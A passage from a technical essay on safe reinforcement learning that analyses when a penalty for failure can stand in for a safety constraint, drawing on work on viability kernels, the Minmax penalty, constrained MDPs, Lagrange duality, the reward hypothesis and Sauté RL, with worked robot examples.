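Both thresholds depend on the highest reward the agent can collect before it fails. If rewards have no upper limit, there may be no sufficient penalty, because some unsafe run may earn more than whatever penalty the designer chose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives this as its main reason for not penalising violations. The objection matters little for a robot that earns a fixed amount per parcel, but more for an agent whose reward is a quantity such as trading profit, unless the designer caps it.

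The limit on the time to failure is just as important. Suppose an agent can leave the kernel and then delay the inevitable failure by any finite number of steps. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 that is 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.03, so any gain with a higher present value outweighs it. Raising the penalty only makes the agent delay failure longer.

In a deterministic task with finitely many states, there is always a limit to how many steps an agent outside the kernel can last before failing. If it lasted for more steps than there are states outside the kernel, it would have to visit one of them twice. It could then repeat the same loop forever without failing, which would put those states inside the kernel. But this limit can be too large to be useful. The satellite's grid has 120,701 states, and a penalty based on that many steps at γ = 0.6 would have more than 26,000 digits.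 The actual thresholds are near 100 because a satellite outside the kernel fails quickly. Thomas and colleagues likewise rely on violations that follow soon after the mistake.

Many standard continuous-time models of motion have no such limit. They assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the state causes only a proportionally small change in the motion. Failure can then take arbitrarily long from states just outside the kernel, and the value no longer drops abruptly at the boundary. Massiani and colleagues reply that these models are wrong on this point. A common model of walking robots includes states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps, whereas real robots that can avoid falling can come to a stop within about two steps. A model of landing honeybees predicts that they never quite touch down, but real bees do land, because they stretch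 out their legs.

That reply is plausible for falls and collisions, which are abrupt, but less convincing when the agent can exceed a limit by a small amount. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) studies such a case, with a running penalty that grows with the distance outside the permitted region. As the strength of the penalty tends to infinity, the solution approaches that of the constrained problem. At any finite strength, the agent may still leave the region.

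The theorems also require that outcomes be certain and that the risk budget be zero. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under disturbances as long as there are some states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. They show by example that the result can fail when the budget is above zero.

Finally, the agent has to maximise its return exactly. Many current algorithms instead maximise the return plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. The bonus helps the agent explore, but it also makes the optimal policy give every action a nonzero probability. Suppose the agent has one safe and one unsafe action, and the value of the unsafe one, including future bonuses, is lower by 10. The agent takes the unsafe action with a probability of 0.005% at a temperature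 of 1, and 12% at a temperature of 5.

*Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty makes such an agent completely safe. The designer can bring the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, but the necessary penalty depends on the temperature, and no fixed penalty is large enough at every temperature. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, instead of choosing at random, a large enough finite penalty makes it completely safe.

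The bonus can even improve safety in one respect. In the same paper, agents were trained to lean a pendulum towards 40° from upright, with a penalty of 90 for going beyond 90°. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed further from the limit, and their most probable actions withstood more random disturbance. But in a hopping task with a penalty of 500, some high-temperature agents learned to stand still instead of hopping.

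The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues also uses an entropy bonus, so their bound does not strictly apply to it. They prove a version of the bound for an agent with an imperfect model of its environment. The model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this assumption, the agent chooses a safe action. In their experiments, however, the agent averages over several models instead of assuming the worst, because the cautious version explored too little.

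The problem is harder with neural networks, because their value estimates for safe and unsafe states are linked. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is sufficient in that case. The advice to set the penalty higher than necessary then becomes risky, since very large penalties can make learning unstable. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

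*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) calculates how accurate a learned value function has to be. The agent earns 1 per step until it fails, which ends the run. A safe state is worth 1/(1 − γ), and a state from which failure follows within H steps is worth at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). The learned values still separate the two if their error in every state is less than half the gap, or γ^H/(2(1 − γ)). With H = 10, this allows an error of 45 at γ = 0.99, where safe states are worth 100, but only 0.001 at γ = 0.5, where they are worth 2. A more short-sighted agent therefore needs both a larger penalty and more accurate learned values.

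Even the generous margin is hard to meet in every state. Tan and colleagues trained networks at γ = 0.99 to balance a pole on a moving cart. A plain network scored 493 out of 500 on average. They then sampled states from the whole state space and checked two conditions. The network had to rate failed states as unsafe, and from each state it rated as safe, some action had to preserve most of the safety margin. Both conditions held in only about 48% of the states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75%, and also training it directly on the known value of failed states raised it to nearly 100%. When the researchers used this last version to overrule an agent that acted at random, some runs still ended in failure.

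## When every action carries some risk

In the previous section, an unsafe action always led to failure and the full penalty. Often, an unsafe action only makes failure more likely. An agent that maximises its expected return then multiplies the penalty by the probability of incurring it, and takes the action if the gain is larger than the result.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose the parcel robot can cross a loading bay instead of going round it. Crossing raises its return by 2 but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a lorry hits it, while going round carries no risk. With a penalty of p for a collision, crossing is worth 2 − 0.001p more than going round, so the robot crosses unless the penalty exceeds 2,000. Even a penalty of 1,900, which is 950 times the gain, doesn't change what the robot does.

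An agent accepts an extra probability q of failure in return for a gain g whenever the penalty p is less than g/q. To deter the agent, the penalty has to exceed the gain if failure is certain, and a million times the gain if the added risk is one in a million. Massiani and colleagues note that some earlier work treats the penalty as a setting that controls how much risk the optimal controller takes.

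The effective penalty for failure includes the later reward the agent loses. If a collision ends the run and the robot loses 500 in later reward, a penalty of 1,500 has the same effect as 2,000 did when no later reward was lost. Discounting makes a delayed failure count for less, so the penalty must be larger, as it also must be when failure is certain. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines risk as the probability that a run ever enters an error state, and shows that this equals the expected undiscounted sum of a signal that is 1 at each failure and 0 otherwise.

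If a risk-free policy exists and the task has finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty still makes the optimal agent avoid all risk. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the risky ones have a smallest probability of failure. A penalty larger than the greatest possible gain divided by that probability is enough, with an allowance for discounting. But the penalty can be enormous, and the argument fails when the agent can make its risk arbitrarily small without eliminating it.

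Suppose the robot chooses how far from the edge of the stairwell to walk. At a distance of d metres, its delivery is worth 10 − d and its chance of a fall is e^(−d). If the penalty for a fall is p, the best distance is ln p, where the chance of a fall is 1/p. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot walks 6.9 metres from the edge and falls in one run out of 1,000. A larger penalty makes falls rarer, but never impossible while the robot still makes deliveries. If the robot can also stay in the store room for a return of zero, it does so once the penalty passes about 8,100. With a penalty of 8,000 it still delivers parcels and falls once in 8,000 runs, but with a penalty of 8,200 it makes no deliveries.

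These calculations use the true probabilities, but a trained agent acts on what it experienced in training. With a penalty of 3,000 and a collision risk of 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty is 1.5, so crossing for a gain of 2 is worthwhile. If traffic in the loading bay later doubles the risk, the expected penalty rises to 3 and crossing is no longer worthwhile, but a robot that has stopped learning will keep crossing. According to Massiani and colleagues, how to learn policies that robustly satisfy constraints under unknown disturbances is an open question.

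### When no route is free of risk

Now suppose that both of the robot's routes cross traffic. One earns 10 with a collision risk of 0.0010, and the other earns 1 with a risk of 0.0009. If the penalty for a collision is p, their expected returns are 10 − 0.0010p and 1 − 0.0009p, which are equal when p = 9/0.0001 = 90,000.

| Penalty | Return on the route that earns 10 | Return on the route that earns 1 |
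|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −8 |
| 90,000 | −80 | −80 |
| 100,000 | −90 | −89 |

With a penalty above 90,000, the robot gives up nine-tenths of its reward to cut its risk of collision from 0.0010 to 0.0009. Over 10,000 runs, it earns 90,000 less reward and has nine collisions on average instead of ten.

When outcomes are certain, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm, because it only lowers the value of states that the agent never enters. When every action carries some risk, every policy sometimes incurs the penalty, so raising it can change which policy is best. A designer who sets the penalty at a million to be on the safe side makes the route that earns 1 the best policy.

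Making the penalty for failure infinite doesn't help either, because both routes then have an expected return of minus infinity and the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) addresses this problem in tasks where the agent may enter a state from which it can no longer reach its goal. For example, if people climbing Mount Everest consider their lives infinitely valuable, every plan has an infinite expected cost, since every plan carries some risk of death. The paper therefore replaces the infinite penalty with a two-stage rule. The agent first finds the plans with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then chooses the one with the lowest cost.

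They also analyse a finite penalty, using the example of someone who remembers a concert in another city on the day it takes place. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. An ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the ordinary flight. Kolobov and colleagues show that with a high enough finite penalty, the optimal plan also satisfies the two-stage rule.

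Even the finite model needs a correction. Suppose that the only action in some state costs ε(p + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end with a penalty of p. The expected cost is

ε(p + 1) + (1 − ε)p = p + ε.

The state is therefore worse than the dead end itself, even though the agent can still reach the goal, and raising p does not change the excess of ε. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent accept the penalty p and give up in any state. This makes sense for a concert, where giving up has the same result as failing, but less so for a collision, since a robot that gives up has not hit anything.

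### The Minmax penalty

ROSARL, short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", is the most direct attempt to calculate a sufficient penalty when outcomes are uncertain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. If the lowest achievable rate for a robot is nine collisions in 10,000 runs, a policy with that rate counts as safe, but one with ten collisions does not.

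The original version of the theory, from 2023, covers tasks without discounting in which every run ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. The designer replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a new one, which should lie below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest average duration of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of failure. The proof requires that any two policies differ in that probability by at least C in some state.

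The formula is again the ratio of gain to risk. Compared with a policy that fails less often, a riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in task reward, and its probability of failure is higher by at least C. If the penalty for each failure is greater than (R_max − R_min)D/C, taking the extra risk always lowers the total reward. For the robot's two routes through traffic, if each takes one step, the range of rewards is 9, D is 1 and C is 0.0001, which gives 90,000 as before.

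Longer runs require a larger penalty because they give the agent more time to collect reward. Low controllability also requires a larger penalty because the agent gains little safety by giving up reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and D = 10, the reward for failure must be below −20 if C = 1, below −40 if C = 0.5, and below −2,000 if C = 0.01.

To motivate the theory, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the optimal policy for a small "chain-walk" task under a range of penalties. A penalty that is too small can make the optimal policy unsafe, while one that is too large can slow learning. They therefore aim for the smallest sufficient penalty, which they call the Minmax penalty.

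### Testing the theorem

Two policies may fail equally often. The corridor round the stairwell and the corridor with a needless loop both have no chance of a fall, so their failure probabilities differ by zero. That makes C zero, and no finite penalty satisfies the formula. The theorem excludes this case by assuming a "controllable" environment, but the assumption also excludes most realistic tasks, since nearly all of them can be done in two equally safe ways.

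This gap is easy to close. The proof does not have to compare policies that fail equally often, because the choice between them does not affect safety. C can then be the smallest difference in risk above zero, which is 0.1 for the routes past the stairwell. Near-ties remain a problem, because if two routes differ in risk by one in a hundred million and in reward by 9, the penalty has to exceed 900 million before the agent reliably takes the safer one.

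The bound on the gain also requires the range from R_min to R_max to include zero. Otherwise, a difference in the length of runs can change the return by more than the formula allows. For example, if the drone does not discount and its landing platform is seven steps away, flying to the platform returns −7. R_min and R_max are both −1, so the formula gives a threshold of −1. A crash reward of −5 is well below that threshold, but the drone still crashes because −5 is better than −7. Counting zero as the highest reward corrects the formula. With D = 7 and C = 1, the threshold becomes −7, and any lower reward for a crash makes the drone fly on.

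The other half of the 2023 theorem states that if the reward for failure is above the threshold, meaning the penalty is too small, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. This cannot be right, because some tasks favour safe behaviour anyway. The robot at the stairwell is a counterexample when γ = 1 and it has only two routes, the corridor and the short cut. Rewards run from 0 to 10, D is 6 and C is 0.1, so the threshold is −600. According to the theorem, the robot should take the short cut if a fall has a reward of zero. But the corridor returns 10 and the short cut 9, so the robot takes the corridor. It would do so even if the designer set the reward for falling to 9, since the short cut would then return only 9.9. The error in the proof of this half is the replacement of a negative term with a positive one.

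The claim still holds for the worst case, since a smaller penalty may be insufficient for some task rewards. In the 2024 revision, Nangue Tasse and colleagues adopt this worst-case form, defining the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. They use D and C to derive lower and upper bounds on it instead of an exact value. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do so in every task without the computing time growing explosively with the size of the task. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the upper bound, which may be far larger than the task requires.

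### Estimating the penalty during training

The practical algorithm does not need D or C. In its latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe transition. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values, and the designer has nothing to tune.

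The penalty partly adjusts to chance, because the agent calculates it from values that the penalty itself lowers. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst state, apart from the penalty, is worth 0. From the worst state, the agent fails with probability q even if it acts as well as possible. The lowest value is then −qp, so the penalty settles where p = 1 + qp, or p = 1/(1 − q). This is 1.3 for q = 0.25, 2 for q = 0.5 and 10 for q = 0.9. If failure on the next step is certain, the lowest value is −p and no value of p satisfies the equation, so the penalty grows for as long as the agent keeps updating its estimate of such a state.

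The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this penalty. In the choice between the two routes through traffic, the values range from about 10 at the start to about zero when the run is over. The algorithm therefore sets a penalty of about 10, but minimising the risk takes a penalty of more than 90,000. The robot keeps the route that earns 10. Many designers would prefer that route, but it is not safe by the paper's definition.

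Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where the agent starts next to lava and has to reach a goal without stepping into it. A slip probability sets how unreliable the agent's moves are. With a slip probability of 0.25, they compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Larger penalties slowed training, and smaller ones produced agents that soon ended up in the lava. The learned penalty balanced training time and safety well. It rose with the slip probability, as the calculation above suggests, but stayed between roughly 1 and 3 even when that probability was 0.5. The agent took a short path to the goal or a longer and safer one, depending on the slip probability. Its failure rate still rose with the slip probability, which was unavoidable because it started next to the lava.

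The main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the chosen task, a robot steers round obstacles to reach a goal, which moves each time the robot gets there. The researchers made the task harder by ending the run, with a reward of −1, at the first collision. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update, and compared the result with three baselines:

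- TRPO alone, which sees only the −1;
- TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a weight on collisions during training to try to meet a limit on expected cost;
- CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, which tries to respect the limit at every update.

The researchers set the limit for the last two to zero, the best setting they found. They averaged the results over ten training runs, although the page for Nangue Tasse and colleagues' code lists only three random seeds.

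All three baselines achieved high returns, but their runs were short because they took risky paths that often ended in a crash. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its return was lower, partly because the robot also gets reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct paths.

The result supports penalties as a training method more than it counts against separate limits. A policy that met a limit of zero would never collide, so the two constrained algorithms evidently failed to solve the constrained problem. If every policy carries some risk, no policy can meet that limit, and the algorithms have no solution to converge to. Massiani and colleagues also cite some support for penalties from an earlier benchmark, in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints in Safety Gym and did better than CPO.

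In a further test with a single large obstacle, random actions replaced the agent's own with a probability of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, which made little difference to failures or returns. The theory covers only failures that end the run, but another test used the original version of the main task, in which a collision does not end it. The agent therefore received the learned penalty at every unsafe step. It still violated the constraint less than the baselines, whose limit was now 25, but it struggled to earn reward.

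### Least risk, a price or a limit

Geibel and Wysotzki reject minimising risk as a general aim, writing that "one is not interested in policies with minimum risk". For example, minimising risk would make the robot give up nine-tenths of its reward to avoid one collision in 10,000 runs. The robot would also be hard to train, because it would need about 760,000 runs on each route to tell a risk of 0.0010 from one of 0.0009 with reasonable confidence.

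When an agent minimises risk, its behaviour also depends heavily on what counts as failure. If a parcel robot can end a run harmlessly by staying in the store room, its safest policy is never to deliver anything. The Everest model avoids this by maximising the probability of reaching the summit, but it then counts turning back alive as a failure, just like dying. Geibel and Wysotzki distinguish these outcomes by allowing runs to end in states that are neither goals nor errors. The Everest example has a further weakness, since people who placed infinite value on their lives would not attempt the climb.

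Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very cautious, and that some failures matter more than others: breaking a vase is not as bad as hitting a baby. They suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each kind of failure, so that an agent with a small weight on lava might walk close to it. With such weights, the agent can again trade the risk of failure against reward, and the designer has to decide how bad each failure is.

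A penalty is the natural choice when whatever is damaged can be repaired or replaced. If repairing the robot costs the equivalent of 3,000 units of reward, the designer can set the penalty from the repair bill without knowing anything about the routes. The robot then does not cross the loading bay for a gain of 2, and it takes the one of the two routes through traffic that earns 10, as its owner would. A penalty also leaves the robot something it may do in every task, whereas a limit below 0.0009 would rule out both routes through traffic and leave it no option.

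Geibel and Wysotzki argue for limiting the probability of an error because a large negative reward for errors leaves it unclear how likely an error still is. In their approach, the designer chooses an acceptable probability and the agent maximises its return within that limit. In their main application, a controller keeps the outflow of a chemical feed tank steady while limiting the probability that the tank's level or concentrations leave their permitted ranges. They also find it inappropriate in some cases to include a penalty for errors in the return, as in a chemical plant where the return is the yield and an error could be an explosion that kills people.

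With a penalty, the risk the robot accepts also rises with the reward, as it did at the stairwell when the reward for a delivery doubled. A robot with a penalty of 3,000 would start to cross the loading bay if the gain rose from 2 to 4. That is the right response if a collision leads only to repair costs. But if the lorry driver could be hurt, whoever sets the reward for fast deliveries is also setting the accident rate, perhaps without knowing it. A limit on the probability of a collision would stay the same when the reward changed.

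## Risk budgets that no fixed penalty reproduces

With a fixed penalty for falls, the parcel robot takes the short cut either on every run or never, so it falls in ten runs out of a hundred or in none. If its owner accepts five falls per hundred runs, the robot could use this budget exactly by taking the short cut in half of its runs. Its average return would then be 7.0, halfway between 8.1 for always taking the short cut and 5.9 for never taking it.

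No fixed penalty makes this even mixture the only best choice. The robot switches from one route to the other at a penalty of about 24.4. At that penalty the two routes are worth the same, so every mixture of them is equally good.

### A budget of 0.01

Massiani and colleagues make the same point with their example of a tie. In it, γ is 0.1, the safe action earns nothing, and the unsafe action earns 1 but leads to failure on the next step. The discounted cost of that failure is 0.1, and the limit on expected cost is now 0.01.

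If the agent takes the unsafe action with probability θ, its expected return is θ and its expected cost is 0.1θ. The constrained problem is therefore to

maximise θ subject to 0.1θ ≤ 0.01,

and the solution is θ = 0.1. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of p for failure, the agent instead maximises

θ − 0.1θp = θ(1 − 0.1p).

The agent always takes the unsafe action if the penalty p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At p = 10, every probability θ from 0 to 1 has the same score, so the penalty does not single out the correct value of 0.1. This assumes that the agent chooses once. If it chose again at every step until it failed, the correct probability would be 1/11 per step, but the critical penalty would still be 10.

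The critical penalty does not depend on the budget. If the designer raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.05, the correct probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, but the two actions would still tie at a penalty of 10.

The mismatch arises because an agent with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while the best policy within a risk budget often must randomise. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. A budget of zero is different because the agent must avoid the unsafe states on every run. The designer could delete every action that leaves the viability kernel, leaving an ordinary decision problem with an optimal policy that does not randomise.

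### When the best action depends on other runs

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two rewards. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. The constraint requires the second reward to average at least zero over all runs, so it works like a limit on cost.

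Let β be the share of runs that start on the left, and q the probability that the agent moves right from there. The second reward averages (1 − β) − βq, so q can be at most (1 − β)/β.

| Runs that start on the left | Best probability of moving right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 2/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 |
| 100% | 0 |

Runs that start on the right build up a surplus on the second reward, which can offset a shortfall in the other runs. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often runs start on the right. This dependence never arises with a single reward, because some policy is then optimal from every starting state. If the designer adds the second reward to the first with a weight of λ, moving right has a value of 1 − λ. The agent then always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1, whatever β is.

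With one constraint, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and with n constraints, in at most n states. However, Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people want to know why the system acted as it did.

An agent that may not randomise has to stay on the left if more than half of the runs start there, and it then earns half as much as the best randomised policy. Szepesvári also presents a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy without randomness satisfies the constraints. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N cities exactly once. The agent travels between cities and earns 1 whenever it leaves home. Two constraints fix its return at exactly what it would earn by leaving home once every N steps. A policy that never randomises can achieve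 this only by making such a round trip.

### Lagrange multipliers and strong duality

The standard mathematical link between a limit and a penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on expected cost. With J for expected return, J_c for expected cost and d for the budget, the Lagrangian of a policy π is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising the return with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

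A policy that stays within the budget has J_c(π) ≤ d, so its L is at least as high as its return. For each penalty, the maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the budget. For the parcel robot, d is 0.045, because discounting reduces a 5% chance of a fall on the second step to 0.9 × 0.05.

| Penalty λ | Chance of a fall under the best penalised policy | Upper bound on the return within budget |
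|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.65 |
| 20 | 10% | 7.20 |
| 24.4 | anything from 0 to 10% | 7.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 40 | 0 | 7.70 |

The lowest bound equals the return of the even mixture of routes. This equality, called strong duality, holds for every CMDP with finitely many states and actions and at least one policy within the limits. Return and cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible visit frequencies are exactly the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations. The CMDP is therefore a linear programme, and strong duality is a standard theorem for linear programmes.

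Using the best multiplier as a fixed penalty gives an ordinary problem, but a policy that solves it may exceed the risk budget or have a lower return than the budget permits. Szepesvári calls the mistaken belief that the two problems are interchangeable the "scalarization fallacy". Strong duality makes their optimal values equal, but not necessarily their optimal policies. At a penalty of 24.4, a robot that always takes the short cut and one that never does both have a Lagrangian of 7.00. But the first falls twice as often as the owner allows, and the second has a return of only 5.9. Their Lagrangians are equal because the term λ(J_c − d) penalises the first robot for exceeding the budget and rewards the second for leaving part of it unused.

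Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent who adapts can beat any strategy except random play. Similarly, only the even mixture of routes would keep its Lagrangian at 7.00 if λ changed. Raising λ would lower the Lagrangian of a robot that takes the short cut more than half the time, and lowering λ would do the same for a robot that takes it less than half the time.

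A fixed penalty does work when the penalised problem has only one solution at the best multiplier. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one at that multiplier, so if the penalised problem has only one solution, it must also solve the constrained problem. For example, the robot that chose how far from the stairwell to walk fell in one run out of p with a penalty of p, so a penalty of 20 gives exactly the 5% its owner accepts. But the right penalty depends on the rest of the reward. If each extra metre from the edge reduced the reward by 2 instead of 1, the same penalty would lead to falls in 10% of runs, and the designer would have to raise it to 40.

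### A task that no weighting singles out

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that ties at the best multiplier are common in ordinary tasks. In their example, an agent monitors two regions connected by a base. From the base, it must go to one of the regions, and from a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

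One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally between the three places. To encourage this with a single reward, the designer could pay 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. The outcome depends on the weights:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base on every second step and spends half of its time there.
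- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that region and stays there.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

The desired policy is optimal only in the last case, where every other policy is optimal too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remark that its optimality there gives no information about how to find it.

An agent with memory could solve this task without randomness. It could go from the base to the first region, stay there for two steps, return to the base, spend two steps in the second region and start again. It needs memory because the three states do not record where it has been.

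### Can one reward express any goal?

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with constraints on expected values, because combining the rewards into one is generally not enough to solve them.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test the hypothesis without cost constraints. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step, and policies that do not randomise. One way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if exactly those policies are optimal. They prove that some tasks have no such reward. One example is asking an agent in a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction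 that is.

A risk budget can create a task in which the agent has two actions and has to use each of them in exactly one of two states. Suppose a robot has to cross two wet patches, and the budget allows it to cross only one at full speed. It may cross the first fast and the second slowly, or the reverse. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, fast and slow must be equally good at each patch. Crossing both patches fast is then also optimal, although it exceeds the budget.

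The designer could avoid the problem by choosing one of the two acceptable policies and rewarding the robot for following it. This works for any policy that never randomises, but the designer has to know the solution before training starts.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

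Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Under their definitions, a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

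- completeness: any two options can be compared;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed in equal proportion with a third;
- continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

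Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on expected cost can violate independence. Suppose the limit is 0.5. Plan A earns 1 at no cost, plan B earns 3 at a cost of 1, and plan C earns nothing and costs nothing. A is better than B, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its chosen plan or plan C. Choosing B is now better than choosing A, because it earns 1.5 on average instead of 0.5, and its expected cost of 0.5 is within the limit.

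This reversal could be an argument against the budget rather than the axiom. Plan B still has a cost of 1 when the coin selects it, the same as when the limit ruled it out. The reversal makes sense for an owner who pays for all of a fleet's accidents and cares only about the total. It is harder to defend if each run puts a different person at risk, since harmless runs elsewhere do not make the person in the robot's way any safer.

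The task with two actions and two states violates only the axiom about time. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward can always express preferences that satisfy the other four axioms if it may depend on the whole history. A designer can therefore fix this failure by adding memory to the state. But memory of the current run cannot fix a violation of independence, because an average over runs is not a property of any single run.

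### Adding the spent budget to the state

A penalty can therefore enforce a budget that applies to each run separately, as long as the agent knows how much of the budget it has spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this idea into a general method. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". In terms of rewards, the construction is as follows:

1. The agent gets a counter z, which starts at the budget: z₀ = d.
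2. After each step, the counter falls by the cost c of that step: z′ = (z − c)/γ. Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the next step, where discounting makes a given cost count for less. Without discounting, the rule is simply z′ = z − c.
3. The counter becomes part of the state. Its next value depends only on its present value, the state and the action, so the problem is still a Markov decision process.
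4. The reward stays the same while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, the agent receives −n at every step instead, where n is a large number.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm solves the new problem.

A run stays within its limit exactly when z never drops below zero, as with the unspent budget that Wachi and colleagues track. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the optimal value approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty. Any solution to that problem with a finite value keeps every run within budget with probability one.

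Suppose a robot comes to three narrow doorways. Squeezing through a doorway saves time, for a reward of 1, but scrapes the paint with probability 0.5. Going round is safe but earns no reward. The budget is one scrape per run, and there is no discounting.

| Rule | Average reward | Average number of scrapes | Runs with more than one scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 2 for each scrape | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
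| Penalty above 2 for each scrape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most one scrape on average | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| At most one scrape in every run, no counter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At most one scrape in every run, with counter | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0 |

A limit on the average lets the robot squeeze through two doorways, for instance the first two, so it scrapes itself twice in a quarter of its runs. A limit on every run rules out the second scrape. Under that limit, a robot without a counter can only plan to squeeze through one doorway, while a robot that counts its scrapes can squeeze through each doorway until it has scraped itself once, then go round the rest. Any n above 2 produces this behaviour, because squeezing through with no budget left gains 1 and has a 50% chance of leading to the penalty.

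The construction doesn't help with the original stairwell problem. A fall ends the run, so a robot can't fall twice, and a limit on every run either forbids the short cut or has no effect. In the example from Massiani and colleagues, a single failure counts for 0.1 against a budget of 0.01, so a limit on every run would also ban the unsafe action. Tracking the spent budget is useful for quantities that build up in small amounts, such as wear, energy use or minor contacts.

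Sootla and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on a simulated double pendulum, using five random seeds and 100 test runs for each policy. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit on average, but their costs were low from some starting positions and high from others, as in Szepesvári's example. Some runs resembled those of an unconstrained agent. TRPO with the counter performed best overall. When the researchers removed the counter but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious and left part of its budget unused.

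Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but such runs became more common again at 10,000 and 100,000, which the paper attributes to numerical problems. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget, so the guarantee for an optimal policy did not always hold for the trained one. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

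The budget is only the counter's starting value, so an agent trained with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 could work with budgets of 40, 60 or 80 without further training. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have to find a new penalty and retrain the agent for each new budget.

### Using the counter for an average limit

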